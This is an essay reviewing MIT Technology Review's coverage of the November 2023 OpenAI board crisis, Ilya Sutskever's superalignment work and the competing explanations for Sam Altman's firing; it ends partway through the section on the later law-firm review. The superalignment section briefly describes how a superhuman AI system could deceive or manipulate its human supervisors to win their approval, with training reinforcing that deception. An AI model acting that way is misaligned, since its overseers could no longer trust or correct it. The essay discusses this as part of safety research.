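# MIT Technology Review's coverage of the OpenAI board crisis, November 2023

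## The firing and return of Sam Altman, and what the magazine published

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, with little explanation. By Monday evening almost all the staff had threatened to leave, and late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board.

MIT Technology Review already had relevant unpublished material. Its writer Will Douglas Heaven had recently interviewed Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, about the dangers of very powerful AI, and Sutskever was one of the four directors who fired Altman. The magazine explained the crisis largely through Sutskever, as a dispute over how fast OpenAI could safely move.

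### Who could fire the chief executive

OpenAI's investors had no power to hire or fire its senior managers through the board. In an ordinary start-up, venture capital firms usually have that power because they take board seats along with their shares, as the law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI usually means AI that can do the intellectual tasks a human can. OpenAI defines it in more economic terms, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work".

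By 2019 OpenAI wanted billions of dollars for computing and staff. In *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) announced a new profit-making company. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first round. Anything above the cap would go to the charity, whose board would control the company. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the mission came first, even if it cost them some or all of their financial stake. The papers opened with a warning about this in a large purple box. Directors who held a stake could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

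According to the same announcement, the safety staff's job is "ensuring those systems are aligned with human values". In AI research, alignment means making an AI system do what its makers or users intend. By 2023 Sutskever was working on the harder problem of aligning future systems that would outmatch people in almost every way.

Microsoft was the largest investor. It put in $1 billion in 2019 and billions more afterwards, much of it, according to Fan and Nguyen, as computing rather than cash. It had no seat on the board and no vote on the chief executive. The board also had the right to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not extend to technology beyond that point. Fortune (2023) reported during the crisis that the directors answered to no shareholder or owner at all, and quoted the line in OpenAI's charter that explains why: "Our primary fiduciary duty is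 to humanity." (The charity still has control today, but since October 2025 it has held ordinary shares in a restructured company, of which Microsoft owns roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.)

The board had shrunk from eight people in March 2019 to six in November 2023. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chairman. The other three came from outside. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. To remove Altman, the outsiders needed one insider's vote for a majority, and Sutskever joined them. The four also removed Brockman from the board.

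### The five days

**Friday 17 November.** At noon, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Brockman described the call in posts on X, which O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. In a separate call shortly afterwards, Sutskever told Brockman he was being removed from the board. Brockman said the only member of the management team who had known beforehand was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board made interim chief executive.

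OpenAI explained the firing in *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023), which said that a "deliberative review process" had found that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The statement said this had hindered the board's work and that the board no longer had confidence in him. It gave no example of anything Altman had concealed or misstated, and OpenAI declined to supply one when the Associated Press asked. The statement also said Brockman would stay on as an employee, but he resigned that evening, and several senior researchers left too.

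Staff had little information, so they looked for clues in what the directors and managers told them. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, Sutskever suggested at a company meeting that the board had needed to dismiss Altman so that OpenAI would build AGI "that benefits all of humanity". Some employees took this to mean that the board thought OpenAI was moving too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then ruled out several explanations and attributed the dismissal to poor communication. By Saturday, two explanations were circulating inside the company, one about safety and one about how Altman dealt with the board.

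**Saturday 18 November.** Murati tried to rehire Altman and Brockman while the board searched for a successor to Altman. In *What's next for OpenAI*, the magazine's main analysis, Heikkilä (2023) reports that Altman and OpenAI employees pressed the directors to resign and set them a deadline, which passed without result. Fan and Nguyen cite reports from the same day that the board itself wanted Altman back, under pressure from investors and staff, though if it did, it soon changed its mind.

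On Sunday 19 November, Altman went to OpenAI's headquarters and posted a photograph of himself wearing a visitor's badge. That night the board told staff he would not return. It replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there.

Accounts differ on which of these two announcements came first. Heikkilä puts Microsoft's before Shear's appointment, as does WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023), while Fan and Nguyen date Shear's appointment to the 19th and Microsoft's announcement to the 20th. The order matters little, because in WIRED's chronology the board had refused to take Altman back some hours before Nadella made the offer, so Microsoft was reacting to the board's decision in either case.

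**Monday 20 November.** OpenAI's employees sent the board an open letter, which I will call by its usual name, the staff letter.

The letter's signers wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They complained that the board had never produced written evidence for its allegations, despite many requests, and had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Both complaints come from one side of the dispute. The signers warned that they might move to Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone, unless all the directors resigned, two new independent directors joined, and Altman and Brockman returned to their posts.

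Published figures vary because the number of signatures grew through the day. Heikkilä reported over 500 on Monday morning. Gulf News, in *Reports said as many as 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed*, had a similar early count and listed Murati among the signers. By 5:10 pm Eastern time, WIRED counted 738 of about 770 employees, or roughly 95%. Fan and Nguyen later gave a lower figure, nearly 670 of 700, but WIRED's is the better one to use because it has a time attached.

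Sutskever also signed the letter, which demanded his own resignation. Shortly before it came out, he had written on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he had never intended to harm OpenAI.

On the night of Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that it had an "agreement in principle" for Altman's return, as 404 Media reported in *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*. Fan and Nguyen date the return itself to the 22nd. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman of the new board. The other directors were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, one of the four who had fired Altman. The staff got most of what they had asked for, but not the replacement of the whole board, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained a seat on it.

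The formal handover followed on 29 November. In messages OpenAI published that day, Altman confirmed that Sutskever had left the board and wrote that the company had not lost any employees. Microsoft gained a place on the board as a non-voting observer. Taylor promised an independent review of the episode, and in December the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out.

### What MIT Technology Review published

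The magazine covered the crisis from the Monday to the Friday of the following week, mostly in two newsletters. The Algorithm is a weekly on AI, and The Download is a weekday round-up of technology news by Rhiannon Williams.

- **20 November:** The Download took up the crisis in its first edition after the firing.
- **20 November:** Melissa Heikkilä and Heaven published their analysis, "What's next for OpenAI". It went out in The Algorithm under Heikkilä's name.
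- **21 November:** The Download ran a short summary of the analysis under the same title, MIT Technology Review's *What’s next for OpenAI* (2023), with a link to the full piece.
- **22 November:** The Download reported Altman's return and advertised a live discussion, in an edition by Williams (2023), titled *What’s behind the chaos at OpenAI?*.
- **22 November:** Heaven, Heikkilä and the executive editor, Niall Firth, held that discussion on LinkedIn, with a start time of 11:30 am Eastern.
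- **24 November:** The Download looked back at the magazine's reporting on OpenAI over the year, in an edition by Williams (2023), titled *Inside OpenAI’s wild year*.

Only one of these is a substantial written analysis. Heikkilä and Heaven begin with a timeline from Friday afternoon to Monday morning, then ask what comes next for OpenAI, Microsoft and AI in general. They wrote while Shear was in charge of OpenAI and Altman appeared to be moving to Microsoft, so much of the piece concerns a situation that lasted about two more days.

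The piece's original reporting came mostly from before the crisis. It drew on unpublished remarks that Sutskever had made to the magazine in September, and on an interview from the week of the firing in which Nadella told the editor in chief, Mat Honan, that Microsoft and OpenAI were "codependent". The only new outside source was Amir Ghavi, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, who spoke about the industry's surprise. On the firing itself, the piece has only the board's official wording and Sutskever's public apology. No director explained the decision to the magazine. Even so, the newsletter's introduction called the affair an "AI-safety coup", and The Download repeated the phrase the next day.

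In the edition of 22 November, a short item on Altman's return led a list of ten stories from around the web, and Williams linked to the Washington Post, the New York Times and the Financial Times for details. The New York Times story covered months of strain between Altman and the board, which the Monday analysis had barely mentioned. WIRED had been the first outlet to obtain the staff letter. MIT Technology Review was not competing for that sort of news, but it had earlier reporting based on access to the people involved, and its look back on 24 November pointed readers to that work again.

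The live discussion might have filled some of the gaps. Williams promised an analysis of who would benefit, who would suffer and what the upheaval meant for the development of AI. When it took place, the speakers knew that Altman was back. No recording or written account of the discussion has been found, so it is impossible to tell whether Heaven and Heikkilä had changed their minds since Monday.

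## What Ilya Sutskever told the magazine before the crisis

MIT Technology Review published Heaven's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, on his hopes and fears* (2023) on 26 October, about three weeks before the firing. Sutskever had helped to create the GPT series, the language models behind ChatGPT. He told Heaven that his priority was no longer building the next GPT model, but working out how to keep an artificial superintelligence from going rogue. A superintelligence is an AI that outmatches humans in almost every way, and nobody had built one in 2023.

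Sutskever's record made this harder to dismiss. As a student in Toronto he worked under Geoffrey Hinton, when most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end. In 2012 he, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, a network that learned from a million labelled photographs and recognised objects far better than any other software. At Google he showed that the same approach worked on sentences. OpenAI struggled at first, but he told Heaven he had always believed that "one doesn't bet against deep learning", because researchers found a way round each obstacle within a year.

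### From the human brain to superintelligence

Sutskever used AGI in its usual sense of AI that can do any task a person can, but he called it "a useful threshold, a point of reference" rather than a scientific term. He was sure someone would reach it, but he wasn't sure OpenAI would be first.

Sutskever based his confidence on a comparison with the brain. A neuron combines incoming signals and passes one on through a fairly simple process. The units of an artificial network do much the same, using arithmetic instead of chemistry and electricity. So if a brain can do something, Sutskever argued, "then a big artificial neural network could do something similar too". He had given a fuller version of the argument in March 2023, quoted in Wikiquote's *Ilya Sutskever*. People recognise what is in a picture quickly despite having slow neurons, he reasoned, so a smaller artificial network should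 also manage it, given enough examples.

AlexNet and the GPT models are good evidence for this in vision and language. But the argument doesn't establish how large a network would have to be to do everything else, or whether any known training method would make it capable of that. Heaven called the comparison with the brain a simplified metaphor. Sutskever later became less sure that size was enough. In November 2025, according to Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Ilya Sutskever*, he said he did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he estimated that a machine that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

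In the 2023 interview, Heaven was sceptical about AGI, writing that it sounded more like a wish-granting genie than something that could exist. Many researchers thought it would need major conceptual breakthroughs, and some thought it would never come. Sutskever predicted that AGI would cure diseases and solve global warming. Heaven commented that with a technology that doesn't exist "you can say whatever you want about it", a remark reproduced in a summary on the Dukakis Institute's website.

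The doubt that AI systems could ever match people at research was fair in 2023, but it is now outdated. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that machine intelligence was starting to exceed that of humans "in transformative ways". Jakub Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, so he has an interest in the claim, but AI systems do now carry out research projects.

To show what superintelligence might look like, Sutskever pointed to AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was one no strong human player would have made. Commentators thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. People had studied Go for thousands of years without finding that idea. AlphaGo could only play Go, but Sutskever asked Heaven to imagine the same kind of insight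 applied to everything, and said systems with that kind of insight would "see things that we don't see".

Heaven also asked Sutskever whether he had been joking when he posted in February 2022 that "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious". Murray Shanahan, a researcher at DeepMind and Imperial College London, had replied that this was true in the sense that a large field of wheat might be slightly pasta. Sutskever had not been joking. He compared a language model to a Boltzmann brain, an imaginary brain that random fluctuations briefly bring into being. On this view, something might be there while a person is talking to the model and gone when the conversation ends. He called this "a possibility that's very hard to argue against", which is true but doesn't make it likely.

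As the interview was ending, Sutskever raised the question of what place people would have among much cleverer machines if they did manage to keep superintelligence from going rogue. One possibility, he said, was that "many people will choose to become part AI", with the most daring going first. Heaven asked if he would do it himself, and he said maybe. Business Today's *OpenAI cofounder says humans might become part AI when superintelligent machines rise* (2023) turned this into a suggestion that he might be among the first.

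### The case for superalignment

Superalignment is OpenAI's term for aligning a superintelligence. It is also the name of the team that Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike set up in July 2023 to work out how to do this. The interview covers their reasoning briefly, and other material from the same year gives more detail.

In 2023, companies trained chatbots using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Leike explained to 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on careers and global problems, people look at several answers from a model and choose the one they prefer. Companies use those choices to train the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. The method depends on people being able to tell which answer is better.

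People can usually judge a dinner recipe, but they may not understand the output of a system much smarter than they are, and they will reward whatever seems right to them. *AISN 14*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, described a worse case, in which the system deceives or manipulates its supervisors to win their approval. Training would then reinforce the deception. Leike told Heaven that existing methods would fail for this reason, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) stated that the company had no way to steer or control a superintelligence, which it thought could arrive within the decade.

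OpenAI proposed to hand much of the problem to AI:

1. Build an automated alignment researcher that is roughly as capable as a human one.
2. Run it on a vast amount of computing power, so that it does the work of a very large research staff.
3. Have it align a somewhat more capable system, which then helps to align the next, and so on up to superintelligence.

Leike liked the second step because it is easy to scale. He pointed out in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that adding more automated researchers only means buying more chips. The first step matters most, though, because any hidden fault in the first automated researcher could pass to every system after it. This is a reason to start at roughly human level, where people still have some chance of checking the work. OpenAI planned to have other AI systems help with the checking, and to search automatically for bad behaviour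 and for suspicious patterns inside the model. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them.

OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems. It also promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over those four years. Heaven and many others reported this as a fifth of its computing power, but the pledge excluded anything OpenAI bought after July 2023, so the team's share of the total was bound to shrink as the company grew. Even so, *AISN 14* described the pledge as the largest single commitment to alignment by any leading AI company or government.

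Sutskever's idea of success was a machine that looks on people the way parents look on their children, which he called "the gold standard". He told Heaven that he didn't have children but wanted to. In TIME's *Ilya Sutskever*, a profile from the same year, he said he thought this was possible because parents reliably act in the interests of a baby, though it is far weaker and less intelligent than they are. He wanted to know how nature produces that attachment, so that researchers could produce it in a machine.

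This aim differs from the one in OpenAI's announcement, which asked how to make very intelligent systems "follow human intent". Parents who love a small child do not do whatever the child says, and an AI that felt the same way about humanity might well overrule people for their own good. *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, a commentary on another interview, had noted a similar gap. When Sutskever talked about people controlling a superintelligence, he only compared it to preventing a meltdown in a nuclear reactor. The commentary judged his views compatible with OpenAI's documents but quite different in emphasis. Unfortunately, Heaven did not ask him about this, though it bears on who would be in charge if superalignment worked.

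### The critics

Heaven quoted three well-known industry critics who had mocked the July announcement on X. Abeba Birhane, who worked on AI accountability at the Mozilla Foundation, thought it was a lot of grand but empty language for one blog post. Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute shuddered at the thought of ChatGPT being even more closely aligned with OpenAI's own technologists. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, joked about whose alignment was bigger. Heaven wrote that these familiar dissenters were a reminder that some people saw OpenAI as leading from the fringe.

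Sutskever replied that superalignment was "an unsolved problem" and that too few of the leading machine-learning researchers were working on it. He said he was doing so partly out of self-interest, since it was obviously important that any superintelligence "does not go rogue". That is a reasonable answer to Birhane, if one accepts that superintelligence is coming. It doesn't address Gebru's concern about whose wishes the machine would serve, which would be more serious if the system obeyed OpenAI perfectly.

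### What the interview leaves out

The interview does not mention the board and contains no signs of a quarrel, though readers went back to it after 17 November to look for them. Altman appears only in the background, as one of OpenAI's early backers and as its public face. A former colleague recalls Altman describing Sutskever as one of the most respected researchers in the world. The interview also contrasts Altman's summer of "glad-handing politicians" with Sutskever's life of going to work and going home, in a passage that the Lifeboat Foundation's excerpt reproduces. Heaven presents this as a difference in temperament and does not connect it to any disagreement.

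Nor did Sutskever say that OpenAI should release its products more slowly. He seemed delighted by what ChatGPT had done for his field, where it "has allowed machine-learning researchers to dream". The nearest he came to a warning about companies was to remark that many people worried whether they could manage so powerful a technology, and he attributed the worry to others. He had moved his own work from building models to making them safe, which is compatible with wanting his colleagues to carry on building. (The magazine did have remarks of his from September about tension between products and research, but it published those only after the firing.)

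The claim that Sutskever and Altman disagreed about how quickly to commercialise AI came from anonymous sources in a Bloomberg report, not from the interview. Mollman (2023) presented the report and the interview together in *Who is Ilya Sutskever*, published the day after the firing. Read alongside the report, the interview seems to explain why the two men disagreed. On its own, it shows only that Sutskever took the danger seriously. OpenAI did too, at least publicly, as it had announced the superalignment team under its own name.

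### What became of the superalignment team

The team published its first results in December 2023, a few weeks after Altman's return. Nobody could yet study people supervising a superhuman machine, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns and colleagues used a weak model to supervise a strong one. They had a small model, about as capable as GPT-2 from 2019, label a set of examples, then trained the far more capable GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistaken ones. GPT-4 outperformed the small model and, on language tasks with an improved training method, roughly matched GPT-3.5, the generation between them. This was encouraging because GPT-4 had not simply copied the small model's errors. But it still performed worse than it could with correct labels, and the method worked less well on other kinds of task.

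Both leaders left five months later. Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's superalignment team dead in the water after two key departures* reported that Leike followed shortly afterwards with a post that read "I resigned". Within days, OpenAI dissolved the team, ten months into its planned four years, and moved its work into other research groups. Leike then complained publicly that safety had come second to products and that the team had at times struggled to get computing power.

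Sutskever made no such complaint. In his resignation statement, which Hetzner (2024) reported for Fortune, he said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" and praised its leaders, including Altman. People are usually polite when they resign, so this is weak evidence of what he thought. His decision to co-found a company called Safe Superintelligence is better evidence. Its first product would be a safe superintelligence, and GZERO Media's *What is safe superintelligence* quotes an interview in which he said the company "will not do anything else up until then". He wanted it free of the competitive pressure that comes with selling products. Yet the company's founding announcement also promised to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. By 2024, Sutskever objected to the commercial race, but he was not asking for slower research.

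OpenAI kept the central idea of the 2023 plan. Pachocki lists building an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, among the company's main priorities. One part of the essay is headed "Teaching machines to love". AI agents already do a good deal of OpenAI's research, but Fortune (2026) reported that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. The problem the team had until July 2027 to solve is still open. Pachocki believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes companies will slow down voluntarily.

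## The magazine's explanation: a dispute over safety and speed

In "What's next for OpenAI", Heikkilä and Heaven attributed Altman's firing to an argument inside the company between people who wanted to launch products quickly and people who wanted to slow development down to make sure it was safe. They wrote that this tension had "vexed OpenAI from the very beginning", and they put Altman and Sutskever on opposite sides of it.

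### The evidence for a dispute over speed

Less than two weeks before the firing, Altman announced so many new products at OpenAI's first developer conference that he told the audience they needn't clap each time. By the Monday after the firing, the board had given his job to Shear, who had written in September that he favoured slowing AI down. If the current speed was 10 and a pause was 0, Shear wrote, the right target was 1 or 2. A board that wanted to go slower would likely choose someone with that view. This is some of the best evidence in the article, although Heikkilä and Heaven used it to predict what OpenAI would do next rather than to explain the firing.

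They also pointed to an earlier split, in which Dario and Daniela Amodei left senior jobs in research and safety at OpenAI in 2020. Dario went on to co-found the rival company Anthropic, and Heikkilä and Heaven stated flatly that it was founded because of the conflict between speed and safety. Dario Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI, which Tech Brew described in 2026, lend support to this. He had argued for a "merge and assist" clause in the charter, under which OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was about to reach AGI first, and help it instead. But the Amodeis also objected to how Altman treated people. Fortune (2025), drawing on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reported that they had described his tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Their departure therefore also fits the rival explanation, that people who worked with Altman stopped trusting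 him.

On the same Monday, The Download linked again to Hao's February 2020 feature for the magazine, which she wrote after three days in OpenAI's office and nearly three dozen interviews. Hao found that the company's private behavior didn't match its public image, and she blamed fierce competition and the growing need for money. Employees' pay depended partly on how well they followed the charter, which Brockman recited "like scripture", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020).

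The feature shows that money was already changing OpenAI more than two years before ChatGPT. But Hao's main complaint was that the company had become secretive. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a newsletter summary of the feature, mentions non-disclosure agreements, projects kept quiet and exaggerated claims. Critics had even called OpenAI overdramatic for withholding the code of its language model GPT-2 to prevent misuse. Readers disagreed about the feature in a forum thread called *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review feature*. The AI researcher Rao Kambhampati thought it had the tone of a hit piece without a revelation to justify it. Another reader replied that people will naturally expect openness from a company called OpenAI.

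Reporters with sources inside the company gave the safety explanation much stronger support. Bloomberg's anonymous sources, whom Mollman cited on the Saturday, said safety was central to the firing. They said Sutskever and Altman disagreed about how to reduce harm to the public and how fast to sell products. Goudarzi (2023), in *A tale of two camps* for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted a similar New York Times account, in which Sutskever was growing alarmed about the technology and thought Altman was paying too little attention to its possible harms.

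Hao gave the fullest account that weekend. She had left MIT Technology Review by then, and she and Charlie Warzel interviewed ten current and former OpenAI employees for The Atlantic. Their article described the firing as the culmination of a power struggle between "the company's two ideological extremes". Hao explained the struggle further to Hendrix (2023) in *The Saga at OpenAI*, a podcast recorded the day after OpenAI announced Altman's return. She said that after ChatGPT reached 100 million users, people who wanted to build a business saw how much demand there was, while those who feared AI saw some users abusing the product and concluded that they had been right to want more control. Altman and Brockman, who came from start-ups, belonged to the first group, and Sutskever increasingly agreed with the second. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*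 that The Atlantic's report "strongly supports the theory" of a conflict between speed and caution.

Anonymous sources gave Reuters a more dramatic explanation, suggesting that the board was alarmed by Q*, a research project whose model could apparently do basic mathematics without outside help. *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), in the Columbia Journalism Review's newsletter, noted that other sources soon played down both the breakthrough and its connection to the firing.

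None of these reporters had an on-the-record explanation from a director. Asked why the board had fired Altman, Hao told Hendrix that she had "absolutely no idea". She didn't know who was behind the leaks either. Her reporting is good evidence that two factions existed, but it doesn't establish that the directors fired Altman on behalf of one of them. Gizmodo's *After OpenAI's Blowup, It Seems Pretty Clear That 'AI Safety' Isn't a Real Thing* reported that most people at OpenAI either would not discuss the reasons or flatly denied that safety was among them.

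### From Sutskever's views to the board's decision

Heikkilä and Heaven had no source for the board's reasons, so they worked from what they knew about Sutskever. Their argument, which they never set out formally, runs roughly like this:

1. Sutskever led the firing.
2. He feared that a superintelligence might go rogue.
3. He had told the magazine in September that tension was inevitable at a company like OpenAI.
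4. Therefore he disagreed with the leadership about how to balance products and research, and this was behind the firing.

The September remark was the magazine's only new evidence about the quarrel, and it doesn't support the conclusion. Sutskever said that "tension is inevitable" when an organisation moves fast and has ambitious goals, but he added that he viewed any tension between product and research "as a catalyst for advancing us", because success in one was tied to success in the other. On its face, this is a chief scientist saying that the arrangement works. He may have been speaking diplomatically, as people usually do when a journalist asks about their employer, but in that case the remark is weak evidence either way.

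Heikkilä and Heaven evidently noticed the difficulty, because they followed the quotation with "Yet it is now clear that Sutskever disagreed". The only event since September that had made this clear was the firing. Their reasoning is circular because they inferred the disagreement from the firing and then used it to explain the firing.

Sutskever was also talking about products and research, which is a different subject from speed and safety. A scientist can resent the time and computing power that products take up and still want research to go as fast as possible.

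Sutskever's fear of superintelligence doesn't explain the firing, since Altman professed the same fear. In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published a call for governance of superintelligence, as Goudarzi pointed out. To explain why one of them would fire another, Heikkilä and Heaven needed evidence that Altman had failed to act on the concern. Some of that evidence came out later. In 2025 Hao reported that Sutskever had told three other directors that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI". According to a summary on Slashdot, the board had also found that Altman had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the company's procedure for reviewing the safety of new releases. By that account, safety played a real part in the firing, but part of the directors' complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them.

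It was also unclear whether Sutskever had led the firing. He delivered the news on the video call, so reporters assumed he had. Hao told Hendrix that nobody outside knew whether he was a central player or "just the messenger".

Even if Sutskever led Altman's removal, his reasons alone don't explain it. It took four votes, so any of the directors who voted for it could have prevented it. An explanation also has to account for Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, none of whom the article names. Toner fits the safety explanation most easily. Observers cited by CJR at the end of November said she wanted to go much more slowly than Altman because she feared what an advanced system might do. No similar reports came out that week about McCauley or D'Angelo, and D'Angelo stayed on the board that took Altman back.

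Heikkilä and Heaven wrote that Sutskever had "bizarrely" signed the staff letter, and under their explanation it was bizarre. If he had removed Altman for moving dangerously fast, he was asking for him back only three days later. He may still have been acting out of concern for safety. By Monday the likely alternative was that most of OpenAI's researchers would move to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could restrain them, and he might well have thought that worse. His promise to do everything he could "to reunite the company" fits this reading. His reaction to Altman's return fits less well. Fortune (2023) reported that he posted, "There exists no sentence in any language that conveys how happy I am." The post doesn't refute the safety explanation, because someone making up with his colleagues in public had every reason to sound delighted. But Heikkilä and Heaven should have treated the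 signature as evidence against their account, rather than passing over it in one sentence of the timeline.

MIT Technology Review weakened its case by not telling readers that a charity's board controlled OpenAI and did not answer to investors. Platformer put this at the start of its article the same week. Its writer had once asked Toner whether she would really use the board's power under the charter to halt work on AGI, and she had avoided the question. These powers make the safety explanation more plausible, because stopping a reckless chief executive was part of the board's job. Without this background, the affair looks like a falling-out between two executives, and readers may wonder why Microsoft and the other investors didn't step in.

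### The wider rift

Heikkilä and Heaven called a rift across the whole AI industry "the bigger takeaway". They described a split between "AI safety" people, who believe that unchecked progress could end in catastrophe, and people who think such "doomer" talk is a ridiculous distraction from bias, misuse and economic upheaval.

That rift existed, and some of the critics Heaven had quoted in October were on the second side of it, but it did not fit the quarrel at OpenAI well. Nobody suggested that Altman had fallen out with the board because he cared more about biased algorithms than they did. People who worry about bias and misuse often also want companies to release products more slowly, so they may agree with the "doomers" about speed, and not with Altman.

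Other writers described the dispute in ways that fit the firing better, because they at least put Altman on the side of going faster. CJR contrasted Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about superintelligent AI, with Yann LeCun of Meta, who thought the danger overstated. It said people on LeCun's side were often called accelerationists because they wanted society to help AI develop quickly. A newspaper column that Portside reposted described one camp that saw AI as a tool like the steam engine and another that saw it as closer to an alien life form. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* added that the camps also disagreed about open-source AI, meaning models that developers publish for others to use and modify. Altman still doesn't fit neatly on the faster side, because he had signed warnings about superintelligence.

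The safety explanation influenced the wider debate before anyone had confirmed it. Gizmodo reported that the more fervent accelerationists spent the weekend on X denouncing what they saw as an attack on capitalism. Hendrix suspected that the story would help OpenAI, because talk of a secret breakthrough and frightened directors made its products sound powerful.

### The forecasts

Heikkilä and Heaven published on Monday, the fourth day of the crisis, and OpenAI announced Altman's return on the fifth. Anyone writing that early would have got some things wrong, so it is fairer to judge them by how firmly they made each prediction and whether they left room for what happened.

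The article treated Altman's departure from OpenAI as settled. It described OpenAI as "now a very different company", with Altman and Brockman "gone". It left open whether the two would stay at Microsoft or start a new company, and the lawyer Amir Ghavi suggested that backers could include Mohammed bin Salman or Jeff Bezos. It didn't consider that the pair might return to OpenAI, which was a mistake even on Monday's evidence, because hundreds of employees were demanding it. The article's timeline says that Altman and the staff had called for his reinstatement on Saturday, but its account of Monday's letter mentions only the demand that the board step down. Its advice to "expect more upheaval before things settle" proved right.

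MIT Technology Review wrote that OpenAI under Shear might release products more slowly for a while, or "even switch off its product pipeline". This prediction was reasonable given Shear's public statements, and the magazine hedged it properly. Shear lasted less than 72 hours, which was too short to test it.

**A turn towards superalignment.** MIT Technology Review first wrote that OpenAI "could pivot" towards Sutskever's research. Two paragraphs later it dropped the hedge and asked whether OpenAI could still lead the field "with the company orienting itself even more" towards technology that might never exist. In fact, Sutskever lost his influence. Fortune (2024), reporting six months later on the end of the superalignment team, wrote that he "seemed to disappear" after Altman's return.

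**Microsoft as the winner.** Heikkilä and Heaven wrote that Microsoft and Nadella "seem to have emerged" as winners, and investors agreed. Goudarzi reported that Microsoft's shares fell 1.7% on the Friday and rose 2.1% on the Monday, to a record high. Heikkilä and Heaven expected Microsoft to gain OpenAI's people. The staff stayed at OpenAI, but Microsoft still came out of the crisis well, keeping its partner and gaining an observer on OpenAI's board.

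The magazine was much less careful when it wrote that Microsoft would have "zero problems ditching the startup" if OpenAI's models fell behind its own. Nadella had told the magazine the week before that the companies were codependent. In practice, Hao explained to Hendrix, Microsoft was selling its cloud service, Azure, partly on the promise of access to OpenAI's models. She thought Nadella had offered Altman a job largely to reassure customers and shareholders that they would not lose that access. Microsoft did not drop OpenAI and is still a major shareholder.

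The magazine's most cautious forecast was that if the rift spread to other companies and slowed development, people "may have to wait a little longer" for generative AI's killer app. Development sped up instead. At an OpenAI event in April 2026, Altman said that "the rate of progress is continuing to accelerate", and in September he spoke of "such rapid progress" in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom CJR quoted in November 2023, had thought the directors were trying to slow AI down and would end up speeding it up. He was right about the direction, but it is hard to know how much the failed firing contributed, because AI companies already had plenty of reasons to hurry.

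## The rival explanation: a dispute over honesty and control

The board said it fired Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Heikkilä and Heaven looked for a different cause, which was understandable while the board refused to give examples. But there was already some evidence against the safety explanation. On the Saturday, Lightcap told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with safety, finances or wrongdoing. On the Monday, the day the magazine published its analysis, Shear wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

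Neither Lightcap nor Shear had taken part in the decision to fire Altman. Lightcap was a manager trying to calm the staff, and by Brockman's account he hadn't known about the firing beforehand. Shear is the better witness because he had no obvious reason to hide a safety motive. The directors had just hired him, and he had publicly argued for slowing AI down.

### OpenAI's review

The new board's inquiry supported the old board's statement. OpenAI announced in December 2023 that a committee of two directors, Taylor and Summers, had chosen WilmerHale to conduct it after interviewing several law firms. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

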